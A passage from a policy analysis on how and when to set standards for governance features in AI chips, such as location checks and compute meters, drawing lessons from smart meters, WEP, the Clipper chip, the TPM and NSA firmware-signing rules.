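Many of the meters also depend on 2G and 3G mobile networks, which operators will close by the end of 2033. Jackson's *O2 UK Set to Start 2G Mobile Network Switch Off* (2026) reports that O2 will begin closing its 2G network in summer 2029. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Metering Policy Framework* (2026), about 12 million SMETS1 meters and a similar number of SMETS2 meters could lose their smart functions when their communication services end in 2033. The supplier has to replace the whole SMETS1 meter because its communications equipment is built in, but the affected SMETS2 meters have a separate communications hub that the supplier can replace on its own.

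Cost estimates vary widely. In 2023, a parliamentary committee expected about 7 million smart meter hubs to need replacing, and the government said this would cost about £2 per household, according to ISPreview's *7 million UK smart meters at risk of connectivity loss* (2023). Across about 28 million households, that is £8 per hub, which would hardly pay for a home visit. Wirepas, a communications technology company, estimates that replacing 12 to 13 million meters could cost about £4 billion, or roughly £320 each, according to ServerNews' *С отключением 2G-сетей в Великобритании придётся заменить до 13 миллионов умных счётчиков* (2026). Wirepas may benefit if people think the problem is expensive.

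Suppliers would have had to replace some of these meters by 2033 anyway. The government assumed that meters would last 15 years, so one installed in 2018 would be due for replacement in 2033. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart metering policy framework post 2025* (2026), the network company has extended its service contracts for most SMETS1 meters to 2033, partly to avoid replacing them early. The newer SMETS2 meters have more working life left, but they need only a hub.

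Suppliers needed a separate scheme to pay for the hubs. Their usual financing covered only visits that replaced a meter, and small suppliers especially would have struggled to borrow the money. Ofgem's *Decision 4G Communications Hub only exchange site visits* (2026) therefore set out how to calculate a single repayment for each visit. Computer Weekly's *Public Accounts Committee highlights smart meter failures* reports that the parliamentary committee had recommended that suppliers stop fitting 2G and 3G equipment in new installations. Otherwise, suppliers would keep adding to the number of hubs they had to replace.

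### Remedies for old chips

For each AI chip that misses a standard, the cost is roughly that of the cheapest remedy that works.

| Remedy | What it can do | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Add functions that the existing circuits support | Engineering, then little per chip | Owner may refuse to install it |
| Added hardware | Put a key or sensor on the board or casing | Parts, labour and downtime | Owner may separate it from the chip |
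| Inspection | Confirm location and find visible tampering | Repeated visits | Chip may move afterwards |
| Restricted use | Keep old chips out of some countries or large clusters | Lost value for the owner | Officials still have to find violations |
| Buy-back | Remove chips from chosen places | Market price of the chips | Smugglers may pay more |
| Early retirement | Remove all old chips | Remaining value of every chip | Owner may sell chips instead of scrapping them |

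A firmware update is the obvious first way to try applying a late standard to chips already sold. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so an update could reach most of it through five companies. The other 29%, more than 4 million H100-equivalents, belongs to many more owners and probably includes most of the smuggled chips. A smuggler's customer won't install software that reveals where a chip is, but officials could check the chips that report their location against sales records and look for the missing ones.

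Added hardware works best if the original designers left a place for it, as they did with the SMETS2 hub. The labour can cost more than expected. In 2021, having a supplier's own installer fit a gas and an electricity meter cost an average of £256, against a planned £173, according to the National Audit Office. A technician in a data centre could reach thousands of chips in one visit, but the owner could not use the servers during the work.

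Restricted use suits large cloud companies that want to keep their export licences. A government could, for example, let them run old chips in allied countries but require compliant ones elsewhere. This would have little effect on an owner who has already hidden the chips.

Buying chips back is expensive at scale. At an assumed $10,000 per H100-equivalent, buying 1% of the 15 million would cost $1.5 billion, and buying all of them would cost $150 billion. A buy-back makes more sense for a small group of chips, such as those in a country where smuggling is common. Even there, an owner with a better offer from a smuggler won't sell to the government, and others may keep chips they would have scrapped, hoping for a payment.

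Early retirement costs the most after fast growth, because most of the chips are nearly new. With steady 3.3-fold annual growth, the average age of the installed computing power is about ten months. If owners write off the cost evenly over five years, they still have 83% of it on their books. Three years later they would have only 23%, so a government could destroy much less value by announcing a retirement date three years ahead. It would also have to make owners prove that they had destroyed the chips, because otherwise cloud companies could sell them cheaply and some would reach smugglers.

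## Estimating the cost of an early standard

A late standard leaves old chips without a feature, while an early one can put a bad feature into every new chip. Manufacturers keep building the faulty design until someone finds the fault and a corrected chip reaches production:

faulty chips = annual output × (years to find the fault + years to ship a corrected chip)

Suppose manufacturers sell 10 million AI chips a year, and researchers find a flaw in a required circuit 18 months after sales begin. On the middle design schedule, a new circuit would take another 33 months to reach volume production. By then, manufacturers would have sold 42.5 million flawed chips. If the flaw were in firmware instead, vendors might fix it within a few months, in both new chips and those already sold.

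The cost per chip depends on the feature. A small circuit that turns out to be useless wastes a little silicon, but a guarantee processor could slow the whole chip. If it slowed the chip by 1% and buyers paid in proportion to speed, NVIDIA would lose about $1.1 billion a quarter at its October 2026 rate of sales, or about $18 billion over the 51 months in the example.

Attacks could raise the cost of an early standard. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, points out that American hospitals, companies and government agencies would run the same chips as foreign buyers. Someone who broke the location feature might learn where sensitive systems are, or even disable them, and older chips could keep the weakness after Congress had updated the law. The risk of an attacker disabling chips applies mostly to features that can switch a chip off. Software that only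 answers timed messages gives an attacker much less to exploit.

### Four ways an early design goes wrong

The most familiar failure is a security flaw. The designers had the right goal but made a mistake in carrying it out.

A design can also guard against one adversary while trusting another. A location system might resist smugglers but rely on the chip's seller to report its own customers, even though reporting them could lose the seller business. CSET therefore recommends that a certified third party run the servers that time the chips' replies. Fixing this kind of mistake can be harder than correcting a flaw in the code, because the designers may have to transfer a trusted role from one organisation to another.

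Sometimes the feature works as its designers intended but is of little use, because the quantity it measures is no longer a good indicator of the danger.

Finally, a design may depend on technology that changes, as British smart meters depended on 2G and 3G networks. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can do arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips don't support, so a meter that recognised only Hopper's number formats would miss that work. Digital signatures can also go out of date. NIST's draft plan of November 2024 would stop US agencies from using today's most common ones after 2035, because a large quantum computer could forge them. A chip sold in 2030 might still be running then, and if its read-only start-up code accepts only those signatures, nobody can change the code to accept newer ones.

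### When training compute is the wrong measure

Rules based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, show how a fixed threshold can become outdated. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari notes that this number is fixed, while the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold that covers only the largest training run today will, in two years, cover runs one-sixteenth the size of the largest. The Act lets the European Commission change the number but gives no formula for doing so.

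Raising the threshold would deal with growth, but not with the computation that a model uses after training, known as inference. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, and inference takes about two per parameter for each token the model processes. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses

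6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

which is just under the EU threshold. After it has processed 45 trillion tokens for users, it has done as much computation in use as in training, and none of that counts.

Extra inference can make the same model more capable. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed that the model did better on hard problems when it spent longer on each one. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about a hundred times as much computation as one that writes 1,000, but both count the same under a training threshold.

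Distributed training weakens rules based on cluster size. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre that had fast internal connections and could do more than 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 does about 10¹⁵, so the threshold was about 100,000 H100s. Ten sites with 20,000 each would have had twice that capacity without triggering a report. Large companies can split a training run this way. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023.

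A government can amend a law like this, and the EU can also designate a model as risky on grounds other than compute. Hardware is harder to change. Ansari describes a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for tamper-proof caps that halt a chip once it has done a set number of operations. If designers fixed that number, or the definition of an operation, in silicon, every chip of that generation would keep using it even after regulators changed the rule.

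### Wi-Fi encryption, 1997 to 2012

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, published the first Wi-Fi standard in 1997. It included an optional encryption method called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), which was meant to make a radio link about as private as a cable. The designers wanted a method that cheap hardware could run, and they chose a short key partly because US export rules restricted strong encryption. Few cryptographers examined the design before the IEEE published it.

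Between October 2000 and August 2001, several groups of researchers showed that WEP reused key material too often, failed to detect altered messages and let an eavesdropper work out the key from recorded traffic. A longer key didn't solve the problem, because the flaws were in how WEP used the key.

By then, people owned millions of Wi-Fi devices. The obvious replacement was the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US government was about to adopt. But many of these devices had circuits only for WEP's cipher, and their processors were too slow to run AES in software. The IEEE's engineers therefore designed a permanent replacement for new hardware and an interim one, TKIP, for existing devices.

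TKIP kept WEP's cipher but changed the key for every packet and added a better check for altered messages. Owners could install it on many existing devices as a firmware update. The check still had to be weak because the old processors had little capacity to spare, so the designers made a network shut down for a minute if it detected two forged messages within a minute.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
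| 1997 | IEEE publishes WEP |
| October 2002 | The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, announces WPA, which uses TKIP |
| Spring 2003 | First WPA products pass certification |
| June 2004 | IEEE approves the permanent replacement, which uses AES, and deprecates WEP |
| September 2004 | First products with the permanent replacement (WPA2) pass certification |
| March 2006 | Wi-Fi Alliance makes WPA2 compulsory for newly certified devices |
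| November 2008 | Researchers publish a partial attack on TKIP |
| June 2010 | Payment-card industry's deadline for shops to stop using WEP |
| 2012 | IEEE deprecates TKIP |

The permanent repair became compulsory almost five years after researchers published the worst flaw, and only for new products. Meanwhile, some owners kept using WEP. Canadian privacy commissioners found that the retailer TJX was still using it in July 2005, when intruders entered its systems. The intruders took details of at least 45 million payment cards. TJX began moving to stronger encryption in October 2005 and finished its pilot project in January 2007.

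Waiting a few years might not have made WEP secure if the same people had kept designing it the same way, because cryptographers in 1997 already knew how to avoid several of its mistakes. NIST started work on AES that same year, but it invited designs from anyone, published 15 candidates, and let cryptographers around the world attack them before it chose a winner in October 2000. AES is still widely used. The four years NIST spent on it were useful because so many people were trying to break the candidates.

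Standardizing WEP early did have benefits, because the first Wi-Fi devices might otherwise have had no encryption or several incompatible kinds. Weak encryption was probably better than none for a household, but it was worse than none for a shop that relied on it to protect card numbers.

### The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it, an arrangement known as key escrow. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to a suspect's calls. Each call carried a block of data that identified the chip, so police knew which key to request.

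The encryption method was secret. The government invited five outside experts to examine it, but other cryptographers had to take their word for its strength. Nearly all of the 320 public comments opposed the standard, but the government adopted it for voluntary use in February 1994.

A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a weak check in the design let users keep the encryption while denying police the information they needed to find the key, which defeated the purpose of the chip. Blaze's attack didn't let anyone listen to other people's calls, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes the flaw as one that allowed unauthorised access through the government's backdoor.

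Buyers had rejected Clipper for other reasons before Blaze published. Foreign customers had little reason to buy equipment that American officials could unlock, and people who wanted private communication could already get strong encryption software such as PGP free. AT&T made the only commercial phone device with the chip, and by 1996 the administration had moved on to other escrow proposals.

So few people bought Clipper that there was very little hardware to repair or replace. The government did lose three years and a good deal of trust, and opponents of chip controls still cite the case three decades later. A compulsory feature with the same faults would have done much more harm, because American buyers would have had to accept it and foreign buyers could have stopped buying the product altogether.

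Location checks resemble Clipper less than opponents suggest. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's timing method needs only a software update, that the software can't read the owner's data, and that companies would run the process in the open. The group campaigns for the bill, but these are real differences from Clipper. They apply less well to stricter proposals. Representative Bill Foster plans a bill that would require an advanced GPU to have a valid licence before it could connect. That would give somebody the power to withhold the licence, and foreign buyers might object for much the same reason they objected to Clipper.

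### Standards and regulation in uncertain markets

In a 2017 paper, Knut Blind, Sören Petersen and Cesare Riillo used survey data from German companies to compare how standards and government regulation affected innovation efficiency, which is roughly how much innovation a company gets for what it spends. In markets with little uncertainty, formal standards were associated with lower efficiency and regulation with higher efficiency. They found the reverse in very uncertain markets.

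Their explanation is that regulators in an uncertain market know much less than companies do, so they are more likely to write a rule that fits badly. Companies that write a standard together can pool what they know. In a settled market, regulators have had time to learn, and established companies may use the standards process to hinder competitors.

The market for on-chip governance features is extremely uncertain, so the result favours letting a standards body develop the design before a government requires it. But the result is only moderately useful here, because the survey covered ordinary commercial innovation, and companies in uncertain markets may differ in ways it couldn't measure. Innovation efficiency also doesn't measure whether a standard catches smugglers. And WEP came from a standards body, so the process can produce a bad design even when experienced engineers run it.

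### The dispute over untested mechanisms

In July 2025 seven trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for tests of location systems before legislation. They argued that nobody had shown them to be reliable, secure against adversaries or workable worldwide, and that demonstrations in controlled settings don't reflect large deployments. They also pointed out that many data centres have little or no internet connection. They wanted NIST to lead a feasibility review, and Congress to give export enforcement more money in the meantime.

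John Neuffer, chief executive of the Semiconductor Industry Association, took a harder line in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). He rejected "blanket mandates" for untested mechanisms and warned that they would damage trust in American chips abroad. He offered to work with Congress but didn't propose a test or say what result would satisfy the industry.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls the demand for proof at global scale a "Catch-22", because the associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as a reason for doubt. It says that working prototypes already run on H100s and that data centres without a connection could use on-site audits instead. It also cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. At that rate, delaying location checks for a year of study would let through at most another 140,000 chips that the checks would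 have stopped, and surely fewer, because the checks would not have stopped every chip.

The supporters are right that nobody can test a system on millions of chips without installing it on millions of chips. The other demands are more reasonable, because a few thousand chips are enough for a serious attack test, and a somewhat larger group would show how often honest owners trigger false alarms. CSET's plan takes a middle course by letting companies choose their own methods at first, after which the Bureau of Industry and Security could mandate the best one. This treats the first deployment as the test, which is sensible for software that companies can replace, but with a circuit they would be selling chips that contain a design still being tested and that can't be changed later.

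Some of the industry's argument is now out of date. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence runs on more than 100,000 GPUs, so location software is no longer new or obviously infeasible. But this deployment doesn't show that the software would catch a customer who tried to deceive it.

Early rules also slow down honest buyers. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, a reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin (2026) that American export rules issued in November had added a new layer of compliance for customers who had already passed screening. He said he would still gladly use Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval.

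### What NVIDIA told Representative Foster

If Foster is right that NVIDIA's representatives privately called the bill's requirements feasible, the company doubted them less than its trade association did. He said in the same November 2026 interview that he hadn't asked the representatives why NVIDIA wasn't using such tools voluntarily.

This is useful evidence, but it shouldn't settle the dispute. Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and had already made up his mind when he told Reuters, before introducing his own tracking bill, that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in NVIDIA's chips. He does know more about the subject than most legislators, having designed chips as a physicist, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed with him.

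It's also unclear which measures the representatives had in mind. According to Newsroom America, the bill as drafted would accept inspections, statements by companies or timed signals. Any chip company can do the first two. If the representatives meant timed signals, they went only a little beyond what NVIDIA had already admitted. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports NVIDIA's statement that its GPUs can already gather the necessary data. None of these remarks shows that the checks would defeat a well-funded smuggler who had the chip.

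NVIDIA's public position on the need for checks has changed faster. In October 2026 it called the diversion of controlled products "insignificant", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). On 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA's chips, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He was under heavy political pressure by then, so new technical evidence may have had little to do with the change.

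### Tests of maturity

Regulators and companies could argue for years about whether a feature is "mature" unless they agree beforehand on what would show it. These tests would give them something to check:

| Test | Example of a pass | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attack | Outside team with chips in hand fails to forge a location within six months | Security flaw, wrong adversary |
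| Pilot of stated size | 100,000 chips in at least ten countries run for a year with very few false alarms | Unreliable design |
| Two working implementations | Chips from two companies satisfy the same verifier | Dependence on one vendor's technology |
| Trial against past cases | The measure would have picked out the models or shipments that later caused concern | Wrong quantity |
| Repair drill | Vendor replaces a key and a signature method across the pilot in 30 days | Dependence on technology that changes |

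A regulator can learn little from an attack test unless the testers have about as much money as a real attacker. Suppose a smuggler makes $10,000 on each diverted chip and one successful attack works on every chip of the same design. An attack that costs $5 million to develop then pays for itself after 500 chips, which is less than 1% of the chips that smugglers reportedly took to China in 2024. A team with $50,000 and two weeks could find careless mistakes, but its failure to break the design would be very weak evidence that the design is secure. Testers should also be free to publish their findings once the vendor has had time to respond.

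The size of a pilot determines how rare a problem it can detect. If nothing goes wrong on *n* chips, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. A pilot of 3,000 chips without a false alarm could still be followed by 10,000 false alarms in a fleet of 10 million, and somebody would have to investigate each one. With a pilot of 100,000 chips, that figure falls to 300. The calculation will be too optimistic if the pilot leaves out difficult cases, such as congested networks and data centres near borders.

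A pilot with honest customers can't show whether the system catches cheats, so officials could secretly move some of the pilot's chips to another country and count how many the system reports. If they moved 50 chips and the system reported all of them, they could be fairly confident that it would catch at least 94% of chips moved in the same way. A clever smuggler would move chips in other ways, so this can't replace the attack test.

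The requirement for two implementations comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards and has long required at least two independent, compatible implementations before a specification can reach the highest level. Engineers who build from the same document soon discover where it is ambiguous. For AI chips, the second implementation should come from a different company and run on a different chip, since two NVIDIA products might share the same hidden assumption.

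Fleet Intelligence already has enough chips for a good pilot. It is also open source, according to Martin, which should make an independent attack test easier to arrange. A regulator could begin that test in early 2027 and ask AMD or Google to build a second version at the same time. A guarantee processor can't undergo any of the hardware tests until somebody builds a prototype.

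## Choosing how much of the design to fix

A regulator can require the parts of a feature that have passed their tests before the whole feature is mature, and leave the other parts open. In 2027, for example, it could settle how chips protect their keys without choosing between the three designs for a compute meter. For each part, it can prescribe the mechanism, the result or only the interface. It can also require reserved hardware, meaning circuits built in now for a function that will be specified later.

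| What the rule prescribes | Settled now | Left open | Test of compliance | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Circuit, algorithm or protocol | Very little | Compare the chip with the specification | Every chip has the same flaw |
| Result | What the chip must achieve, and against which attacker | How to achieve it | Try to defeat it | Companies design for the test |
| Interface | Messages between chip and verifier | Everything behind the messages | Connect the chip to a reference verifier | An insecure chip sends correct messages |
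| Reserved hardware | Spare memory, fuses or counters | Their eventual use | Check that they exist and that ordinary software can't alter them | They are too small or of the wrong kind, or buyers distrust them |

A design standard prescribes the mechanism, for example the circuit that signs a chip's location reply and the algorithm it uses. Inspectors can easily check compliance, and chips from different companies will work with the same verifier. But any mistake in the standard goes into every chip that follows it, as happened with WEP.

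A performance standard prescribes a result rather than a design. The Chip Security Act comes close to one, because it would let companies choose how to verify a chip's location. The weakness of performance standards is that officials can enforce only what they can measure. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced emissions during it, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Similarly, a location check could pass a published test but miss a smuggler who uses a method the test didn't cover.

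An interface standard fixes the messages a device sends and receives, and lets companies compete on how the device works internally. Users may then be unable to check the internals, as happened with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security component in most PCs. Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025) explains that users previously had no cryptographic way to check which firmware the TPM was running. The TPM could report on the rest of the computer, but users had to assume that the TPM itself was working properly.

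### Why separate modules preserve options

*The Real Options Approach to Standardization* (Gaynor and Bradner, 2001) uses an idea from finance to argue for standards made of separate modules. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. If the share price falls, the holder can decline to buy and lose only what the option cost. Similarly, a standard-setter that can replace one module can try a new version and keep the old one if the new one is worse.

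Suppose a security standard covers key storage, signatures, logs and counters, and redesigning each part is equally likely to make it better or worse by 1. If the four parts are inseparable, the standard-setter has to accept or reject the whole redesign, and the expected gain is 0.75. If the parts are separate, the standard-setter can keep only the improvements, which gives an expected gain of 0.5 per part, or 2 in total.

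If the gains follow a bell curve instead of coin tosses, the advantage has a simple formula:

value with *j* modules = √*j* × value as a single block

A design split into four modules is worth twice as much as one built as a single block, and a design split into nine is worth three times as much. Gaynor and Bradner took this result from Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark's work on computer design. It leaves out the work of defining the modules, testing each new one, and testing it with all the others. This work is greatest for the module that the most others depend on. On the internet that module is IP, the protocol that carries all the traffic, and its replacement, IPv6, has spread slowly. On an AI chip it is the root of trust, because attestation, logs and licences all rely on it.

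The main evidence is that the internet's protocols beat OSI, a rival set that governments and all the major vendors supported. OSI's designers tried to provide for every need from the start and included five transport protocols, while the internet used two. Internet email began with a four-page specification and grew as people used it. *Modularity and the Evolution of the Internet* (Simcoe, 2013) found a modular structure in data from the internet's two main standards bodies and argued that it helps to prevent diminishing returns. But OSI and the internet differed in many other ways, and Bradner was a senior figure in the body that wrote the internet's standards, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

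Gaynor and Bradner also limited their argument to technologies that change quickly and whose customers will pay for the service even without a standard. AI chips change quickly, but customers mostly won't pay for location checks without a standard, so a regulator rather than buyers has to select the best module, using attack tests. The regulator also has to wait for a new chip before it can replace a silicon module.

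### The Trusted Platform Module

In the early 2000s, the Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium behind the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), chose the hash algorithm SHA-1 over the more widely used MD5. Fortunately so, because weaknesses in MD5 appeared soon afterwards. But according to *History of the TPM*, a chapter in a technical guide to the module, version 1.2 of the specification had SHA-1 built in everywhere. In 2005 cryptographers cut the work of finding two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash by a factor of roughly 130,000, from about 2⁸⁰ steps to about 2⁶³.

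The Trusted Computing Group's *SHA-1 Uses in TPM v1.2* found that the attack didn't threaten most of the module's functions, partly because the TPM often added random values before hashing. It found one exception, in a command for signatures. This wasn't an emergency, but the group began work on version 2.0 because attacks on an algorithm only get better. At first, the group aimed only to make the hash algorithm replaceable, by having each message identify the algorithm it used.

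That small change led to a new design. Engineers had made the old data structures small enough for a single RSA encryption, which limited them to 256 bytes. The structures had room for SHA-1 hashes, which take up only 20 bytes each, but not for longer ones. The engineers had to encrypt the data with a second key and use RSA only to protect that key. The group published version 2.0 in 2014, nine years after the attack on SHA-1. The identifier itself needs very little space, and most of the work came from changing everything that engineers had built to fit one algorithm.

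The replaceable design has since proved useful. In April, Milburn's *New TPM 2.0 specification aims to enhance security against quantum threats* (2026) reported that the Trusted Computing Group had added two quantum-resistant algorithms without needing a version 3. Old chips don't automatically benefit, however. The group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* separates modules that already support the new algorithms from those that can get them through a secure update. A module in neither category keeps its old algorithms. A rule for AI chips should therefore require spare capacity in the chip as well as a replaceable algorithm in the specification.

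Microsoft made TPM 2.0 a requirement for Windows 11 in 2021. SiliconANGLE's *Up to 240 million PCs could be scrapped* (2023) reports an estimate by the research firm Canalys that about 240 million PCs, a fifth of those running Windows 10, couldn't upgrade. The TPM was only one reason, because Windows 11 also requires a supported processor and a secure start-up function (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft's draconian Windows 11 restrictions*).

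The processor rule excluded more machines than the TPM rule did. BetaNews' *80 percent of businesses are not ready for Windows 11* reports a scan of company computers by the software company Lansweeper, in which 57% of workstations passed the processor test and about 65% passed the TPM test. Another 20% had no compatible TPM or had it switched off, so some needed only a settings change. In a later scan, Lansweeper found that the TPM pass rate had risen to about 75% as companies replaced old PCs.

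Microsoft has had to keep supporting many of the excluded machines. Its free security updates will now continue until October 2027, two years after the original end of support (James 2026, *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year*). A regulator that stops accepting an old form of attestation could face similar pressure from owners of working chips.

### Why the NSA puts firmware signing first

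The US National Security Agency (NSA) sets cryptographic rules for military and intelligence systems. Its current set of algorithms, CNSA 2.0, replaces those that a large quantum computer could break. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) gave different dates for different uses in its April edition:

| Use | Support and prefer the new algorithms by | Use only the new algorithms by |
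|---|---|---|
| Software and firmware signing | 2025, starting immediately | 2030 |
| Web browsers, servers and cloud services | 2025 | 2033 |
| Routers and other traditional network equipment | 2026 | 2030 |
| Operating systems | 2027 | 2033 |
| Constrained devices and large key-management systems | 2030 | 2033 |

Firmware signing comes first because the algorithm that checks a signature often can't change during the life of the equipment. Even if the manufacturer updates a chip's firmware to use new algorithms for everything else, read-only start-up code will still check that firmware with the old algorithm. An attacker who can forge signatures under the old algorithm can install different firmware. Every later protection depends on this first check, so the chip needs the new algorithm before it leaves the factory.

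The NSA also chose older, better-tested algorithms for signing firmware. It told vendors to start with LMS or XMSS, two signature methods based on hash functions, instead of waiting for the more flexible ML-DSA. The main drawback of LMS and XMSS is that the signer must never use the same part of the key twice. This complicates signing for the manufacturer, which signs firmware fairly rarely, but doesn't affect the chip.

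This choice gave chip designers much more time. In the December edition, NSA said that new equipment must generally comply from 1 January 2027. It had announced its choice of LMS and XMSS in September 2022, more than four years before that deadline. NIST published the final ML-DSA standard in August 2024, about 28 months before the deadline. On the middle design calendar, a new circuit takes 33 months to reach volume production, so a designer who waited for the final ML-DSA standard would probably have missed the deadline.

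Old chips can also weaken the security of new ones. *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026) gives the example of a network that has converted 99% of its devices. About 98% of its communications are safe from eavesdropping, because both ends must have converted (0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98). But an attacker can still impersonate any of the remaining 1%. A location verifier that accepts old signatures from a few old chips would have the same problem, because a smuggler would only need to imitate those chips.

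Stern's outline for the transition begins with a quantum-resistant root of trust in all new equipment and leaves most protocol changes to software updates three years later. The NSA also wants equipment to have spare memory and processing power for future algorithms, which is a form of reserved hardware. Chip companies that sell to the US military will have to meet these rules, although the rules don't cover ordinary commercial data centres.

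### A sample minimum for an AI chip

A regulator could apply the same approach to AI chips by requiring a small set of circuits that many different policies would need:

| Item | Fix now | Leave open | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected key storage | A unique key that firmware can use but not read, and the attack it must resist | Circuit and casing | Already present in some form on the H100 |
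| Replaceable signature algorithms | A quantum-resistant start-up check, space for larger keys, and a way to turn old algorithms off | Later algorithms | 7 kilobytes for an ML-DSA key and signature |
| Rollback protection | Enough fuses for the chip's working life | When to burn them | 32 fuses for four serious flaws a year over eight years |
| Spare log memory | Protected memory that keeps its contents without power | What to record | 2 kilobytes, as in TPM 1.2 |
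| Readable counters | Counts that firmware can't alter, in a documented format | Thresholds, reports and who receives them | Small, but no published figure for a full set |

This list uses all four kinds of rule. It names the mechanism for the start-up check, sets a result for key storage, fixes the interface to the counters and reserves the log memory. It doesn't include a guarantee processor or an off-switch. Caliptra already provides much of what the first three rows require.

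The space in the second row is needed for the larger signatures. An ML-DSA key and signature at the strength the NSA requires take up 7,219 bytes, compared with about 200 for a common type in use today. The fuses need to hold only a 384-bit fingerprint of the key, whatever the key's size. The chip also needs a fuse that permanently turns off a broken algorithm so that an attacker can't keep using it. But each additional algorithm adds code that may contain mistakes. The NSA warns that such mistakes cause more failures than broken algorithms do, so two algorithms may be safer than five.

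Two kilobytes is enough for a useful log because the chip can keep the full entries elsewhere and protect only the hashes that show whether anyone has altered those entries. At 48 bytes each, 42 hashes would fit, so a chip that saved one a week could cover almost ten months.

Silicon area is unlikely to be the main obstacle. One of the security blocks in Petrie's design for compute metering would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, while the H100 has 80 billion. Designing and verifying the circuits would cost more, especially if the work delayed a chip. The TPM had to be very cheap, so its designers decided against a battery-powered clock and moved everything they could into software. But an AI chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so a few extra components would hardly affect its price.

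The verifier's equipment costs money too. Transformer reports IAPS estimates of less than $1 million for a firmware update, plus about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 servers. The servers would therefore cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. This is well above the total that Ansari cites from the same institute, perhaps because the higher estimate assumes servers near every major data centre. Even the higher estimate is tiny compared with NVIDIA's sales.

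### Circuits that nobody uses yet

CNAS argued in 2024 that effective controls could be urgently needed within several years and would probably take years to develop. If the circuits were already in the chips, a government could respond to a new threat through software.

Location checks show how this can work. NVIDIA put identity keys in its chips for commercial security, and James Petrie told Transformer that location software could use the same keys. The Chip Security Act would allow 180 days for compliance, which is too short to develop a new architecture. That takes two to three years, according to an estimate Transformer cites. But IAPS thinks software that uses the existing keys could be ready in as little as six months.

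Buyers may object to a feature even while it is dormant. In July 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned NVIDIA to explain whether its H20 chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. NVIDIA designed the H20, a less powerful chip, for the Chinese market under American export rules. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the regulators were concerned about possible "tracking and positioning" functions.

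NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied in English and Chinese with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He called built-in controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a hard-wired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". He compared the switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for a customer's parking brake. He argued that good security uses several layers, so that no single fault can disable a system. He accepted software for monitoring and diagnosis if customers know about it and consent.

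This argument is strong against kill switches but much weaker against spare memory or a counter, because neither can stop a chip. NVIDIA's distinction between optional software and compulsory controls has also been less clear since November 2026, when the company began requiring Fleet Intelligence for overseas neoclouds.

Nobody may read the Chip Security Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes this text and says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the wording still lets a company add one voluntarily or a later Congress require one. A foreign buyer worried about abuse has good reason to consider what the hardware could do under a future law as well as what the bill requires.

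Leaving out the circuits wouldn't necessarily satisfy such a buyer either. China questioned the H20 while the American bill was still a proposal, and NVIDIA says the chip had no tracking hardware or backdoor. China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips, so security may not have been its only motive. The episode shows that suspicion is a commercial risk, but we can't tell from it how many sales a modest, well-documented feature would lose.

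A regulator could reduce these risks by reserving only parts that store data or take measurements, and by requiring companies to publish the design. Activation could depend on signed firmware that owners can inspect before they install it, although buyers of smuggled chips would refuse to install it. The regulator should also pay outsiders to attack the circuits while they are inactive. CNAS proposed a public prize for finding flaws in the security hardware of existing chips. Inactive circuits need such testing more than most, because nobody uses them and faults could go unnoticed until a government activates them in millions of chips.

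## Comparing acting now with waiting

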